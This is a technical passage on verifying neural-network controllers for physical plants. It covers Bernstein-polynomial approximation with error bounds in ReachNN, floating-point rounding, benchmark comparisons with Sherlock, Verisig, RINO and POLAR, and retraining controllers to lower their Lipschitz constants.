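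Mathematicians have studied how much Bernstein polynomials with several inputs can magnify changes, mostly in terms of the modulus of continuity. De la Cal and Valle (2000), in *Best constants for tensor products of Bernstein, Szász and Baskakov operators*, measured distance by the largest change in any one input and gave every input the same degree. For k ≥ 3 inputs, the polynomial's modulus can be up to k times the function's. For two inputs, the maximum ratio depends on the degree and lies between 2 and 2.5. Finch gives 2.388 as its largest value across degrees, and 2 as the maximum ratio for one input.

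These constants cover all continuous functions, so they don't translate directly into Lipschitz constants. With one input, the approximation can double the modulus of continuity but never increases the Lipschitz constant. With several inputs, the Lipschitz constant can grow too. For example, the maximum of k inputs has Lipschitz constant 1 in the ∞-norm, but its degree-1 Bernstein polynomial rises k times as fast along the diagonal at the origin. Switching to the ∞-norm therefore doesn't fix the original proof.

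Later papers by the same group kept the theorem unchanged. Fan and colleagues reprint it, still for any number of inputs, and the ReachNN\* paper refers to the 2019 proof for details.

None of this shows that a published "safe" result was wrong. ReachNN computes L as a product of layer norms, which is usually well above the true constant. The printed formula is valid whenever the computed L is at least (1 + √n)/2 times the true constant. For a network that computes the maximum of two inputs, the computed L is 2.29 times the true constant, and 1.21 times would be enough. But this protection is accidental, and a tool that adopts a tighter method for computing L would lose it.

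### Rounding

The bound so far assumes exact arithmetic, but computers round the result of almost every operation, with a relative error of up to u = 2⁻²⁴ (about 6 × 10⁻⁸) in 32-bit floating-point arithmetic and 2⁻⁵³ (about 10⁻¹⁶) in 64-bit. Rounding can affect the Lipschitz constant, the sampled differences and the controller that runs on the physical system.

A Lipschitz constant that is even slightly too low makes the error bound invalid, so the matrix norms used to compute it must not be underestimated. Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, points out that power iteration, a common method, approaches the norm from below. Gram iteration approaches it from above. It starts with the square root of the sum of the squared entries, which is never less than the norm. It then replaces the matrix W by WᵀW, whose norm is the square of W's,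 computes the same quantity and takes a square root. Each repetition gives a tighter upper bound on the norm.

For the hidden layer of the max network, with rows (0, 1) and (1, −1), the iteration gives 1.7321, 1.6266 and 1.6181, and the true norm is 1.6180. Murray runs the iteration in 64-bit arithmetic, tracks the rounding errors and adds them to the result, and proves that the corrected result never falls below the true norm.

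Evaluating the polynomial can also introduce rounding error. On the demonstration controller's starting box, expanding each term of the degree-3 polynomial separately into powers of x₁ and x₂ produces numbers that nearly cancel, and their absolute values can add up to about 4 × 10⁸ times the output. The resulting rounding error is only around 5 × 10⁻⁸ of the output in 64-bit arithmetic, but in 32-bit arithmetic no correct digit is guaranteed. Taking differences of the grid values first, as in the conversion formula for degree 2, avoids most of the cancellation. Sampling with the stored coefficients that Flow\* will use is safest, because the comparison then covers any errors in them.

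The deployed controller is a separate problem, because its output is not a Lipschitz function of its input. However close two inputs are, rounding can move the output by a fixed amount, so a larger L is no remedy. Murray keeps the Lipschitz constant of the exact network and separately bounds how far the rounded output can be from the exact one. The difference grows from layer to layer. If a layer has m inputs, weight matrix W and biases b, and its input vector has length at most r, the new difference is at most about

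‖W‖ · (old difference) + (m + 1)u · ‖|W|‖ · r + u‖b‖,

where |W| is the matrix of absolute values of the weights. The first term is the old error, stretched by the layer. The others are the layer's own rounding errors.

Suppose a ReLU controller has two inputs, two hidden layers of 20 neurons and no biases, and runs in 32-bit arithmetic. Every ‖W‖ is 2 and every ‖|W|‖ is 4. On the box with x₁ up to 0.9 and x₂ up to 0.6, the difference is at most 8 × 10⁻⁷ after the first layer, 1.2 × 10⁻⁵ after the second and 4.6 × 10⁻⁵ at the output. In 64-bit arithmetic, the bound at the output is about 10⁻¹³.

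The tool adds the largest such difference on the box to the sampling bound to cover the deployed controller. The sampled outputs also contain rounding errors, so it must add the largest difference at the cell centres too. Murray's proof for image classifiers adds a rounding term twice in the same way. He reduces the total by also running the network in 64-bit arithmetic at the point where he measures the output. A sampling tool can do this at every cell centre, which leaves only the term for the deployed controller. In the example that term is 4.6 × 10⁻⁵, about a twentieth of a precision of 0.001.

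Rounding matters more when the inputs are large compared with the box, because the rounding error grows with the size of the inputs, while the allowance between sample points depends on the size of the cells. If the example controller's inputs were speeds around 30 instead of values around 1, the bound on the rounding error would be about 0.0013, even on a box 0.1 wide.

Murray found the same effect in image classifiers. Accounting for rounding reduced the share of images with a robustness certificate from 95.7 to 95.5 percent for a network that recognises handwritten digits. For a network that recognises colour photographs, whose inputs were much larger than the permitted disturbance, the share fell from 46.1 to 18.9 percent. Measuring in 64-bit arithmetic raised it to 33 percent, which suggests that much of the loss came from a pessimistic bound.

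Murray searched ordinarily trained networks for images whose certificates would be false because of rounding at the usual disturbance sizes, and found none. He then added a million to the bias of every neuron in the digit network's last hidden layer and cancelled the effect in the output layer. In exact arithmetic this hardly changes the network, and it leaves the product of the layers' norms unchanged, because that product does not include biases. But the rounding errors grew about a millionfold, and the search refuted 24 of the 9,549 certificates that a formally verified checker had issued. A sampling bound that ignores rounding would also miss these errors, because its allowance depends on the same product of norms.

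Murray's theory covers ReLU and other activation functions that a computer evaluates without rounding, which excludes sigmoid and tanh. For those, a tool would need a bound on the error of the particular implementation. Rounding can also make an increasing function decrease in places. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) gives the example of SoftSign, x/(1 + |x|), computed in 32-bit floating point. An interval analysis that evaluates an increasing activation function only at the two ends of an interval can therefore miss outputs unless it widens the result.

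The order of the additions also matters. In 32-bit arithmetic, evaluating from left to right, 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ gives 0, but 2²⁴ − 2²⁴ + 1 gives 1. Graphics processors and software libraries use different orders, and the order sometimes changes from run to run. *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) proves that a verifier can correctly bound the exact network and still miss outputs of the deployed one. They built networks whose behaviour depends on the precision or the order of additions, and none of the eight verifiers they tested caught every case. They conclude that a sound analysis of a deployed network must make strong assumptions about the hardware and software it runs on. Interval methods, for example, are sound if they follow the exact order, precision and rounding rules of a deterministic system.

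For a small ReLU controller, Murray's layer-by-layer bound requires the user to know the number format but not the order in which the processor adds. It holds for every order, as long as the format is fixed and no intermediate result is too large for it. Szász and colleagues suspect that finding the order with the most extreme output is NP-hard, but a worst-case bound on the rounding error makes that search unnecessary.

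## Running the analysis and acting on its verdict

Once sampling has produced an error bound ε for the current box, the tool passes the polynomial and the interval [−ε, ε] to Flow\*, which computes the plant's motion through one control step. The interval acts like a disturbance, so the control input at every reading may differ from the polynomial's value by up to ε. The tool repeats this at every control step until it reaches a verdict.

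### How the error builds up

In the earlier example, the plant is x′ = u and the network stays within 0.01 of u = −x. Each control step adds at most 0.002 to the uncertainty about x but multiplies earlier deviations by 0.8. The total therefore never exceeds 0.002/(1 − 0.8) = 0.01, however long the analysis runs.

Plain Taylor model arithmetic does not account for this correction. If the state has a remainder [−r, r], the same uncertainty enters the control input through −x. Interval arithmetic adds the two sizes as if they were unrelated, so the remainder becomes 1.2r + 0.002 instead of 0.8r + 0.002. The remainder reaches 0.05 after ten control steps and 5.9 after 35. By then, u = −x would have brought every state that started between −1 and 1 to within 0.0004 of zero.

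Dutta and colleagues limit this growth with a Flow\* option called symbolic remainders, which ReachNN\* also uses. The option keeps recent remainders as separate variables so that later control steps can shrink them along with the rest of the state.

A larger set also produces a larger error bound at the next step. Suppose a tool used the a priori bound in this loop, with degree 3 and the true Lipschitz constant of 1. On the interval from −h to h the bound is 0.58h, so one control step turns h into 0.8h + 0.2 × 0.58h, or about 0.92h. After ten steps the set is 0.41 times its original size, while the true factor is 0.11. If the computed Lipschitz constant is three times too high, the set grows by 15 percent per step. Flow\* eventually fails because the flowpipes are too big.

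### What Yes, No and Unknown mean

ReachNN\* compares every flowpipe with the goal set and the unsafe set. It returns Yes if the whole computed set lies inside the goal at some moment within the time limit and no flowpipe has touched the unsafe set. A Yes result is a proof that holds for every starting state.

The analysis returns Unknown if the computed set lies only partly inside the goal, if it overlaps the unsafe set, or if the flowpipes blow up. An Unknown result is not evidence against the controller, because overestimation alone can cause any of these outcomes.

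A superset of the reachable set can sometimes prove that a controller fails. If an entire flowpipe lies inside the unsafe set, every trajectory enters that set. If all the flowpipes up to the time limit miss the goal completely, no trajectory reaches it. But ReachNN\*'s No verdict does not clearly require either condition. Huang and colleagues write that the tool returns No when it detects a flowpipe that "enters the avoid set", yet elsewhere they use the same kind of overlap to explain an Unknown verdict.

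The 2019 results include three "No" verdicts but do not define "No". Two of these verdicts cannot be refutations, because Verisig proved that the same controllers reach their goal. It is safest to treat "No" as "Unknown" until a concrete trajectory confirms the failure.

Another way to confirm a failure is to compute a set that contains only states the system certainly reaches, which Goubault and Putot (2022) call an inner approximation in *RINO*. They took ReachNN's demonstration plant with a sigmoid controller and supposed that x₁ must never exceed 1. The superset crossed this limit, which showed only that a violation was possible, but the inner approximation also crossed it, which proved the violation.

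### The 2019 benchmarks

Huang and colleagues tested 24 controllers on six plants with two to four state variables. Each plant had a ReLU, a sigmoid, a tanh and a mixed network. The networks had 20 neurons per hidden layer, except those for the fifth plant, which had 100. The mixed networks combined ReLU with tanh, or with sigmoid for the fourth plant. The table gives the time in seconds for each successful proof, and a dash means the tool proved nothing.

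| Plant (state variables) | ReLU, ReachNN | ReLU, Sherlock | Sigmoid, ReachNN | Sigmoid, Verisig | Tanh, ReachNN | Tanh, Verisig | Mixed, ReachNN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (2) | 3,184 | 41 | 779 | – | – | – | 589 |
| 2 (2) | 128 | 3 | 280 | – | – | – | 543 |
| 3 (2) | 982 | 139 | 1,467 | 27 | 1,481 | 26 | – |
| 4 (3) | 396 | 19 | 253 | 7 | 244 | 7 | 108 |
| 5 (3) | 5,487 | 12 | – | – | – | – | – |
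| 6 (4) | 7,842 | 33 | – | 34 | – | 35 | 10,032 |

ReachNN proved 16 of the 24 controllers correct. Sherlock, the tool of Dutta and colleagues, handled only the six ReLU networks. Both tools proved all six, but Sherlock was 7 to 457 times faster. ReachNN and Verisig each proved six of the twelve sigmoid and tanh networks. Both proved the four for the third and fourth plants, where Verisig was 35 to 57 times faster. Only ReachNN proved the sigmoid controllers for the first two plants, and only Verisig proved the sigmoid and tanh controllers for the sixth. ReachNN was the only tool in the comparison that could analyse the mixed networks, and it proved four of them.

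Huang and colleagues attribute the failures mainly to large approximation errors, but the sizes of the error bounds don't fully explain them. ReachNN verified the second plant's mixed controller with a bound of 0.021 but failed on three of the fifth plant's controllers, even though their bounds were below 0.004. The result also depends on how strongly the plant amplifies an error in the control input, how many control steps follow, and how much room for error the goal leaves.

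### How Verisig and Sherlock avoid sampling the whole network

Both faster tools use the formulas of particular activation functions, while ReachNN uses only a Lipschitz constant. Ivanov, Weimer and colleagues (2018), in *Verisig*, start from the fact that the sigmoid S solves a differential equation, S′ = S(1 − S). To compute S(z) for a neuron with input z, they can let a variable y start at 0.5 and follow

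y′ = z · y(1 − y)

for one unit of artificial time, at the end of which y = S(z). All the neurons in a layer run at once, and then the system jumps to the next layer. The network becomes a hybrid system, which switches between several sets of differential equations. Flow\* can analyse it together with the plant, with no separate error bound for the network. A network with L layers of N neurons needs L + 1 sets of equations and 2N variables.

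In tests, the method's running time grew in proportion to the number of layers, while that of an alternative based on integer programming grew exponentially. The method excludes ReLU because the kink in ReLU rules out the kind of equation the method relies on.

Sherlock does use a polynomial with an error interval, as ReachNN does, but finds both differently.

1. Evaluate the network at sample points in the box and fit a polynomial by least squares. Dutta and colleagues used total degree 2 in all their tests.
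2. Cut the box into pieces and replace the polynomial on each piece with a linear function. Interval calculations guarantee that the two differ by at most a chosen tolerance.
3. Write the network and the linear pieces as linear constraints in which some variables must be 0 or 1. Use a solver to find the largest and smallest difference between them.
4. Widen the resulting interval by the tolerance at both ends.

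The third step is a mixed-integer linear program. A ReLU neuron whose input z lies between l < 0 and u > 0 has an output s and a switch d, which is 0 or 1. A standard way to write the neuron is

s ≥ 0, s ≥ z, s ≤ u·d, s ≤ z − l(1 − d).

The constraints force s = z when d = 1 and s = 0 when d = 0. They describe the neuron exactly, so the solver needs neither a Lipschitz constant nor an error margin for the points between samples.

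For the maximum of two inputs on the unit square, the least-squares linear fit is (x₁ + x₂)/2 + 1/6. Only the neuron with input x₁ − x₂ can switch. If it is on, the network's output minus the fit is (x₁ − x₂)/2 − 1/6, which ranges from −1/6 to 1/3. By symmetry, the range is the same if it is off. Two small linear programs thus give the exact error interval, which is 0.5 wide. The exact interval for the Bernstein polynomial of degree 1 in each input has the same width. For that polynomial, sampling at 10,000 points gives an interval about 0.53 wide.

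In the worst case, the solver's work doubles with every neuron that can switch. Small boxes keep the number of these neurons low, but on two of the larger networks the integer program still took 80 and 93 percent of the total time. Both analyses finished in under a minute. Dutta and colleagues also computed flowpipes for a quadrotor with 17 state variables. A Bernstein polynomial in 17 inputs would have 131,072 terms even at degree 1 in each input.

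ReachNN failed on Fan and colleagues' mixed controllers for the demonstration plant at Lipschitz constants of 100 and 390, and they ran similar tests on Sherlock and Verisig. Sherlock verified ReLU networks with constants of 8.3, 50 and 93.6 in 6 seconds each, and its flowpipes hardly grew. Verisig's analysis of tanh networks with constants of 11.3, 100 and 400 broke down after 22, 14 and 5 control steps, respectively. Fan and colleagues conclude that the blow-ups come mainly from how the tools enclose the network, not from the controllers' behaviour.

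### Sampling on a graphics processor

ReachNN\* runs the same sampling on a graphics processor (GPU), which applies one calculation to many points at once. Huang and colleagues report that this made the tool 7 to 422 times faster. The time for the first plant's ReLU controller fell from 3,184 seconds to 26, below the 41 seconds Sherlock took in 2019. The sixth plant's ReLU controller still took 1,126 seconds, compared with Sherlock's 33.

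The largest speedups, 422 and 334 times, came from two controllers for which both versions returned No. Among the proofs in the published table, speedups range from 7 to about 122 times.

Faster sampling can change the error bound and the verdict only if the saved time goes toward a finer grid. With four inputs, even a hundredfold speedup allows a grid only about three times finer. Memory is another limit. The instructions for the tool by Huang and colleagues specify 3 GB for the first five plants and 8 GB for the sixth.

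### Remedies for an Unknown verdict

Which remedy could work depends on whether the largest sampled difference or the allowance makes up more of the error bound. For the second plant's tanh controller, one of the five Unknown cases, the largest sampled difference contributed at least 0.0094 to the bound of 0.0194, so no grid could have reduced the bound by much more than half.

A finer grid shrinks only the allowance. This could help with the fifth plant's tanh controller, because the allowance can account for the entire bound of 0.0039. But the plant has three state variables, so a grid ten times finer in each would have a thousand times as many points. The 2019 run took 7,051 seconds, and if most of that was sampling, the finer grid would have taken about 80 days.

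Raising the degree reduces the approximation error but does not change the allowance. Going from degree 3 to 6 roughly halves the error where the network is smooth and cuts it by about 30 percent at a kink. The polynomial grows from 16 to 49 terms with two inputs, and from 256 to 2,401 with four. The highest total degree also doubles, so Flow\*'s limit on the order can cancel the reduction in error.

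Splitting the starting box into smaller ones helps with both parts of the bound. Halving every side produces 2ⁿ boxes, and the tool must return Yes for each. In the first control step, a smooth network's approximation error falls to about a quarter of its previous value. At a fixed precision, each small box needs only about 1/2ⁿ as many sample points, so the total amount of sampling stays about the same, but the Flow\* computation grows by a factor of 2ⁿ. Splitting also allows trajectories from different boxes to enter the goal at different times, which the test on a single box does not allow. Dutta and colleagues recommend splitting for plants whose trajectories spread apart before they converge, but warn that it can require a lot of computation for large models.

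A tighter Lipschitz constant shrinks the allowance without extra sample points. For a network with five layers of 20 neurons, running the small semidefinite programs described earlier at each of 50 control steps would add less than four minutes. Tightening the constant is probably the best first step when the allowance dominates, because it takes little computation and does not change the controller. It does not reduce the sampled difference, and a tool that adopts it must also use the corrected allowance for several inputs.

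If none of these remedies works, the user can change the controller itself.

### Retraining the controller

Huang and colleagues first tried retraining on their cart-pendulum network. They wanted to check that the cart's position was between 2 and 4 after 25 control steps, but with the original network, the error bound became too large at the tenth step. They trained a new network to reproduce the original's outputs, with an added penalty proportional to the product of the layers' norms. This cut the computed Lipschitz constant from 874.5 to 14.7, and the flowpipes became much tighter. With four inputs, the smaller constant reduces the number of sample points needed for a given precision by a factor of about 12 million.

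The weight of such a penalty is hard to choose, because the Lipschitz constant stays high if it is too small and the new network imitates the old one badly if it is too large. Fan and colleagues replaced the weighted sum with a method that treats the two aims separately. The imitation loss is the average squared difference between the two networks' outputs. The Lipschitz loss is (L − L\*)², where L is the new network's computed Lipschitz constant and L\* is a target. Let g and h be the gradients of the imitation loss and the Lipschitz loss, respectively. Moving the new network's weights a little against either gradient lowers the corresponding loss.

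If g · h is positive, a single step can lower both losses, and the method steps along the line that bisects the angle between g and h. If g · h is negative, lowering one loss tends to raise the other. The method then removes the conflicting part of g and uses

g − (g · h / ‖h‖²) h,

which is perpendicular to h. For example, if g = (1, 0) and h = (−0.6, 0.8), the result is (0.64, 0.48). A small step against this direction improves the imitation and, to a first approximation, leaves the Lipschitz constant unchanged.

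On its own, this rule would keep improving the imitation after it was good enough. So once the imitation error falls below a tolerance, the method swaps the roles of g and h and lowers the Lipschitz constant in a way meant to keep the imitation error steady. It also varies the tolerance at random, between half and one and a half times the chosen value, to avoid getting stuck. The procedure needs only the old network's outputs at sampled states, so it works even if the original training data are no longer available.

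Their main test was a simulated car that drives at constant speed through a corridor, turns a corner and avoids a square obstacle. The state consists of the position (x, y) and the heading θ, with

x′ = cos θ, y′ = sin θ, θ′ = u,

and the network chooses the steering u between −1 and 1. This is a standard model called the Dubins car. The original network had two hidden layers of 20 ReLU neurons and a tanh output. Fan and colleagues trained it on 1.3 million examples from an optimal controller that reaches the target at the 40th control step. They then retrained it with targets of 100 and 0 for the Lipschitz constant, and ran ReachNN on all three networks.

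| Lipschitz constant | Verdict | Time |
|---|---|---|
| 244.3 (original) | Unknown, fails at step 15 | 13 hours |
| 100 | Unknown, fails at step 34 | 13,765 s |
| 13.1 | Yes, target reached at step 40 | 4,657 s |

In simulations, the car appeared to reach the target safely with all three networks, so the two Unknown verdicts were probably failures of the analysis. Verisig did not benefit as much. For a similar series of tanh networks, it reached step 6 with a constant of 348.6 and step 18 with a constant of 17.1, but proved none of them.

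ReachNN\* includes the method as an option. Huang and colleagues used it on the demonstration plant with its ReLU and tanh controller, adding an unsafe region with x₁ between 0.3 and 0.8 and x₂ between −0.1 and 0.4. The analysis of the original network returned Unknown after 12,718 seconds, whereas ReachNN\* proved a retrained network safe in 103 seconds. Retraining took another 245 seconds on average, so the whole procedure was about 36 times faster than the failed attempt. Retraining also changed the verdict from Unknown to Yes for the tanh controllers of the first two plants.

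The proof covers only the new network. It applies to the physical system only if operators replace the old network with the new one, which may steer differently. The car whose controller had the lowest Lipschitz constant turned more slowly and passed closer to the obstacle, so retraining had made the controller easier to verify but reduced the car's actual safety margin.

The imitation tolerance limits only an average, so it does not rule out such changes. For the car, the tolerance was 0.05. If this refers to the average squared difference, steering could typically differ by as much as 0.22 on a scale from −1 to 1, and by more at particular states. Anything the specification leaves out, such as fuel use or passenger comfort, needs testing again.

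In principle, a proof could also cover the old network if the tool bounded the largest difference between the old and new networks on each box and added it to ε. But bounding that difference by sampling requires the old network's Lipschitz constant, which caused the original analysis to fail.

Tools that don't compute a Lipschitz constant can also have difficulty with steep networks. *Taming Reachability Analysis of DNN-Controlled Systems via Abstraction-Based Training* (2022) reports that Verisig 2.0, which carries Taylor models through the network's layers, could not complete the analysis of a plant with four state variables when the network's weights were large. CORA, a tool from another group, can both verify control loops and train robust networks on a GPU, according to *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025).

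### Later comparisons with ReachNN\*

A user can also keep the controller and switch to another analysis tool. Goubault and Putot's RINO represents uncertain quantities as linear combinations of shared variables, each between −1 and 1, and propagates them through both the network and the plant. They compared it with ReachNN\* on nine sigmoid and tanh controllers for the first five plants from 2019. RINO's final interval for an individual state variable was narrower in 21 of 22 cases, often by a factor of 2 to 10.

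Goubault and Putot describe RINO as at least ten times faster in every case, but they measured speedups of 76 to 215 times for seven controllers and about 9 times for the two controllers of the fifth plant. ReachNN\* ran out of memory on a plant with four state variables and timed out on a cruise controller with six. RINO finished these in about 3 and 8 seconds.

ReachNN\* was at some disadvantage in the comparison because it ran without a GPU and with settings from another group's software package. The lack of a GPU may not have mattered much, at least for the first plant's sigmoid controller, where ReachNN\* took 67 seconds. Huang and colleagues had reported 76 seconds with a GPU, though possibly at a different precision.

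On the first plant, RINO's extra precision matters only for the tanh controller. The goal has x₁ between 0 and 0.2 and x₂ between 0.05 and 0.3. For the sigmoid controller, ReachNN\* computed a final set with x₁ between 0.068 and 0.186 and x₂ between 0.124 and 0.250. These intervals are 2.3 and 4.4 times as wide as RINO's, but they lie inside the goal, so the proof succeeds. For the tanh controller, ReachNN\*'s set extends beyond the goal, to −0.016 in x₁ and 0.333 in x₂, so the verdict is Unknown. RINO's set, with x₁ between 0.013 and 0.135 and x₂ between 0.181 and 0.232, lies inside the goal. RINO took less than a second on this case, for which Huang and colleagues had retrained the network.

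RINO's result also depended on its settings. With time steps of 0.01 instead of 0.05, the set it computed for the tanh controller was larger and no longer fitted inside the goal. Smaller steps approximate the plant's motion better, but they also make the tool simplify its sets more often, and each simplification adds overestimation. One successful run is enough, even if other runs or tools fail, because any sound superset of the reachable states that lies inside the goal proves that the system reaches it.

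Inner approximations also put an upper bound on how much a superset overestimates the true range. For the sigmoid controller, RINO's inner approximation shows that the final values of x₁ cover at least the interval from 0.121 to 0.134, so RINO's own superset is at most 4 times as wide as the true range, and ReachNN\*'s is at most 9 times as wide.

RINO requires differentiable activation functions, so it cannot analyse ReLU networks or the mixed controllers that ReachNN was built for. *POLAR-Express* and its predecessor POLAR can handle these networks because they approximate one neuron at a time. *Open- and Closed-Loop Neural Network Verification using Polynomial Zonotopes* (2022) also approximates each activation function separately, using a quadratic polynomial, and its method was faster than the other tools on all but two of its benchmarks. The paper describes the single polynomials that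 Sherlock and ReachNN\* fit to a whole network as "often imprecise".

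## Replacing activation functions one neuron at a time

A sampling grid for the whole network grows exponentially with the number of state variables, but an activation function always has only one input. *POLAR* (Huang, Fan and colleagues, 2021) therefore gives each neuron's activation function its own polynomial and error bound, then combines them layer by layer into a Taylor model of the network. POLAR-Express, the 2023 version by Wang and colleagues, treats ReLU more precisely and runs on several processor threads.

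An earlier tool, Verisig 2.0, passed Taylor models through a network layer by layer. Because it uses only Taylor expansions, it can handle sigmoid and tanh but not ReLU. To keep remainders small, it uses two methods that *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (2026) lists as preconditioning and shrink wrapping. Preconditioning describes a set in coordinates that suit its shape, and shrink wrapping absorbs the remainder into a slightly enlarged polynomial part.

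### The algorithm for one layer

A layer receives one Taylor model for each neuron of the previous layer. Each model's polynomial is a function of the plant's starting state. POLAR then takes four steps.

1. Multiply the Taylor models by the layer's weights and add its constants. This gives a Taylor model of the number z that enters each activation function.
2. Evaluate that Taylor model with interval arithmetic to find an interval [a, b] that contains z.
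3. Choose a polynomial q for the activation function on [a, b] and compute an error bound ε.
4. Substitute the Taylor model of z into q, move all terms above a set order into the remainder, and widen the remainder by ε on each side.

The results go to the next layer. After the last layer, the control input is expressed as a Taylor model that is a function of the starting state, which is the form Flow\* needs.

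If q is a Bernstein polynomial of degree k, the third step evaluates the activation function at k + 1 points. To bound the error, POLAR cuts [a, b] into m equal segments and finds the largest difference S between q and the activation function at their centres. The bound is

ε = S + L·(b − a)/m,

where L is a Lipschitz constant of the activation function on [a, b]. This is ReachNN's sampling bound for one input, so the mistake in the allowance for several inputs does not arise. L has to hold on the whole interval, though. The proof in the paper's appendix refers to the constant on each segment, which can be too small where the function is flat and its polynomial is not.

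For a precision of τ, a neuron needs L·(b − a)/τ sample points. For a sigmoid neuron on an interval of width 1 with a precision of 0.001, that is at most 250 points. A network with three layers of 64 such neurons needs at most 48,000 evaluations of a very short formula. Under ReachNN's rule, a 12-input controller with a Lipschitz constant of 9.34 would need about 10⁴² evaluations of the network over a box with sides of 0.1.

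The comparison makes POLAR look somewhat better than it is, because its precision applies to a single neuron and not to the output. If 20 neurons each have an error of 0.001 and feed the output with weights of size 0.5, the output can be off by 20 × 0.5 × 0.001 = 0.01. ReachNN measures the error at the output, so its error doesn't accumulate through the network. But POLAR needs only ten times as many points to become ten times as precise, so it is practical to make each neuron's error very small.

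The number of state variables still affects the length of POLAR's polynomials. But POLAR limits the total order of each term rather than each exponent separately, so for plants with many variables its polynomials have far fewer terms than ReachNN's.

### The exact remainder for ReLU

ReLU needs no sampling. POLAR-Express returns z with no remainder if the interval [a, b] lies above zero, and 0 if it lies below. Only a neuron whose interval contains zero needs an approximation, and Huang and colleagues proved exactly how large the approximation's error is.

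Let q be the Bernstein polynomial of ReLU on [a, b], with a < 0 < b. ReLU is convex, so q is never below it, and the two are equal at both ends of the interval.

The slope of q at any point is a weighted average of the slopes between neighbouring grid values, which for ReLU all lie between 0 and 1. To the left of zero, ReLU is 0, so the gap between q and ReLU is q(z), which never decreases as z increases. To the right of zero, the gap is q(z) − z, which never increases because the slope of q is at most 1. The gap is therefore largest at z = 0, where it equals q(0).

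So q exceeds ReLU by something between 0 and q(0). Lowering q by half of q(0) centres the error:

|ReLU(z) − (q(z) − q(0)/2)| ≤ q(0)/2.

The gap reaches both 0 and q(0), so no constant shift of the same polynomial could have a smaller error. The tool only has to evaluate q at one point.

On [−1, 1], the degree-2 polynomial is (z + 1)²/4, so q(0) = 0.25 and the remainder has a half-width of 0.125. The next table compares this half-width with the other error bounds. The sampling column uses 100 points and the ordinary Bernstein polynomial, without the shift. The last column gives the smallest possible error for a polynomial of that degree.

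| Degree | A priori bound | Sampling bound | Exact, after the shift | Best polynomial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.515 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 0.71 | 0.265 | 0.125 | 0.063 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.203 | 0.094 | 0.034 |

Most of the gain over sampling comes from the shift, which halves the error at every degree. At degree 1, the result is the best possible line. Degree 3 gives the same half-width as degree 2 on this interval, so when the interval is centered at zero, an odd degree above 1 adds terms but gives no smaller error than the even degree before it.

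The size of the remainder also depends on where zero lies in the interval. At degree 1, q(0) is −ab/(b − a). For an interval of width 1, the half-width of the remainder is 0.125 if zero is in the middle, but 0.045 on [−0.1, 0.9].

In one test on ReachNN's fifth plant, Wang and colleagues found that the exact remainder produced tighter flowpipes than POLAR's earlier method and cut running time from 7.1 to 1.8 seconds.

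### The maximum of two inputs

The controller max(x₁, x₂) = ReLU(x₂) + ReLU(x₁ − x₂) shows the effect on a whole network. On the unit square the first neuron passes x₂ on unchanged, and the second neuron's input lies between −1 and 1. At degree 2, the Taylor model of the network is

x₂ + (x₁ − x₂ + 1)²/4 − 0.125 + [−0.125, 0.125].

The remainder equals the largest true error, since the polynomial is 0.125 above the network where x₁ = x₂ and 0.125 below it at (1, 0). This is half the largest error of ReachNN's polynomial of degree 1 in each input, which also has total degree 2. The tool evaluates ReLU at only three points.

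Remainders cannot accumulate when only one neuron switches. In a larger network, the remainders of many neurons combine, so how the method handles them matters as much as how accurate each polynomial is.

### Why a more accurate polynomial can give a worse result

For smooth activation functions, POLAR can choose between a Taylor expansion and a Bernstein polynomial. Huang and colleagues give an example in which the approximation with the smaller error on [a, b] is the wrong choice.

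A sigmoid neuron receives the Taylor model

x = 0.1y − 0.1y² + [−0.1, 0.1],

where y ranges from −1 to 1. The two candidates are

q₁ = 0.5 + 0.25x − 0.02083x³, with an error of at most 0.00019, and
q₂ = 0.5 + 0.24855x − 0.004583x³, with an error of at most 0.00024.

q₁ is the Taylor expansion at zero, and the coefficients of q₂ match those of the degree-3 Bernstein polynomial on [−0.3, 0.3]. The true errors are further apart than the bounds, at about 0.000005 for q₁ and 0.00017 for q₂. After substitution, however, the published remainders are about ±0.047 for q₁ and ±0.025 for q₂.

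The figure for q₁ looks too high. Its linear term contributes 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.025, and the cubic term and the polynomial's error add less than 0.001, so the total is about ±0.026. The Bernstein polynomial's remainder is still smaller, at ±0.0252, but only by a few percent.

In this example, q₂ gives the narrower remainder because the uncertainty from earlier layers, ±0.1, is hundreds of times larger than either polynomial's own error. Each polynomial's coefficients scale that uncertainty, and q₂ has smaller coefficients. The polynomial's own error is added only once. POLAR and POLAR-Express therefore substitute the incoming Taylor model into both candidates and keep the one with the narrower remainder.

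Taylor expansions fail on wide intervals for a different reason. The sigmoid is smooth for all real inputs, but as a function of a complex variable it becomes infinite at ±πi, so its Taylor expansion at zero converges only for real inputs between −π and π. At x = 4, the expansion is off by 0.82 at order 3, 1.32 at order 5 and 2.14 at order 7. On [−4, 4], the degree-3 Bernstein polynomial is off by at most 0.11, and the Bernstein error shrinks to zero as the degree grows.

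Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *Chebyshev Polynomial Zonotope Abstractions for Certified Reachability of Learning-Enabled Systems*, prove that this distance limits how wide a set a Taylor expansion of any order can enclose accurately, and that the limit tightens as the activation function becomes steeper. They use a Chebyshev expansion instead, which has no such limit because it approximates the function over the whole interval rather than around its centre. For 1/(1 + 25x²) on [−1, 1] at degree 10, the Taylor enclosure was 3 × 10⁷ times wider than the true range, while the Chebyshev enclosure was 1.3 times wider.

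In their closed-loop tests, the change turned some Unknown verdicts into proofs. These proofs cover a discrete-time version of the plant, so extending them to continuous time requires bounds on the integration error and on the states between time steps. For smooth activation functions, Chebyshev expansions converge much faster than Bernstein polynomials, which makes them the stronger alternative on wide intervals. They do not converge as fast for ReLU because it is not smooth.

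### Symbolic remainders

Within a network, too, plain Taylor model arithmetic treats remainders as independent intervals. Each layer multiplies them by a weight matrix and encloses the result in a new box, which is usually larger than necessary. Over many layers this growth, known as the wrapping effect, can make the remainder too large to be useful.

The max network shows how adding remainders as intervals can overstate the error. Suppose both inputs have a remainder of ±r and both neurons are on. The first neuron outputs x₂, with a remainder of ±r, and the second outputs x₁ − x₂, with a remainder of ±2r. Adding these remainders as intervals gives ±3r, but the outputs sum to x₁, whose true remainder is ±r.

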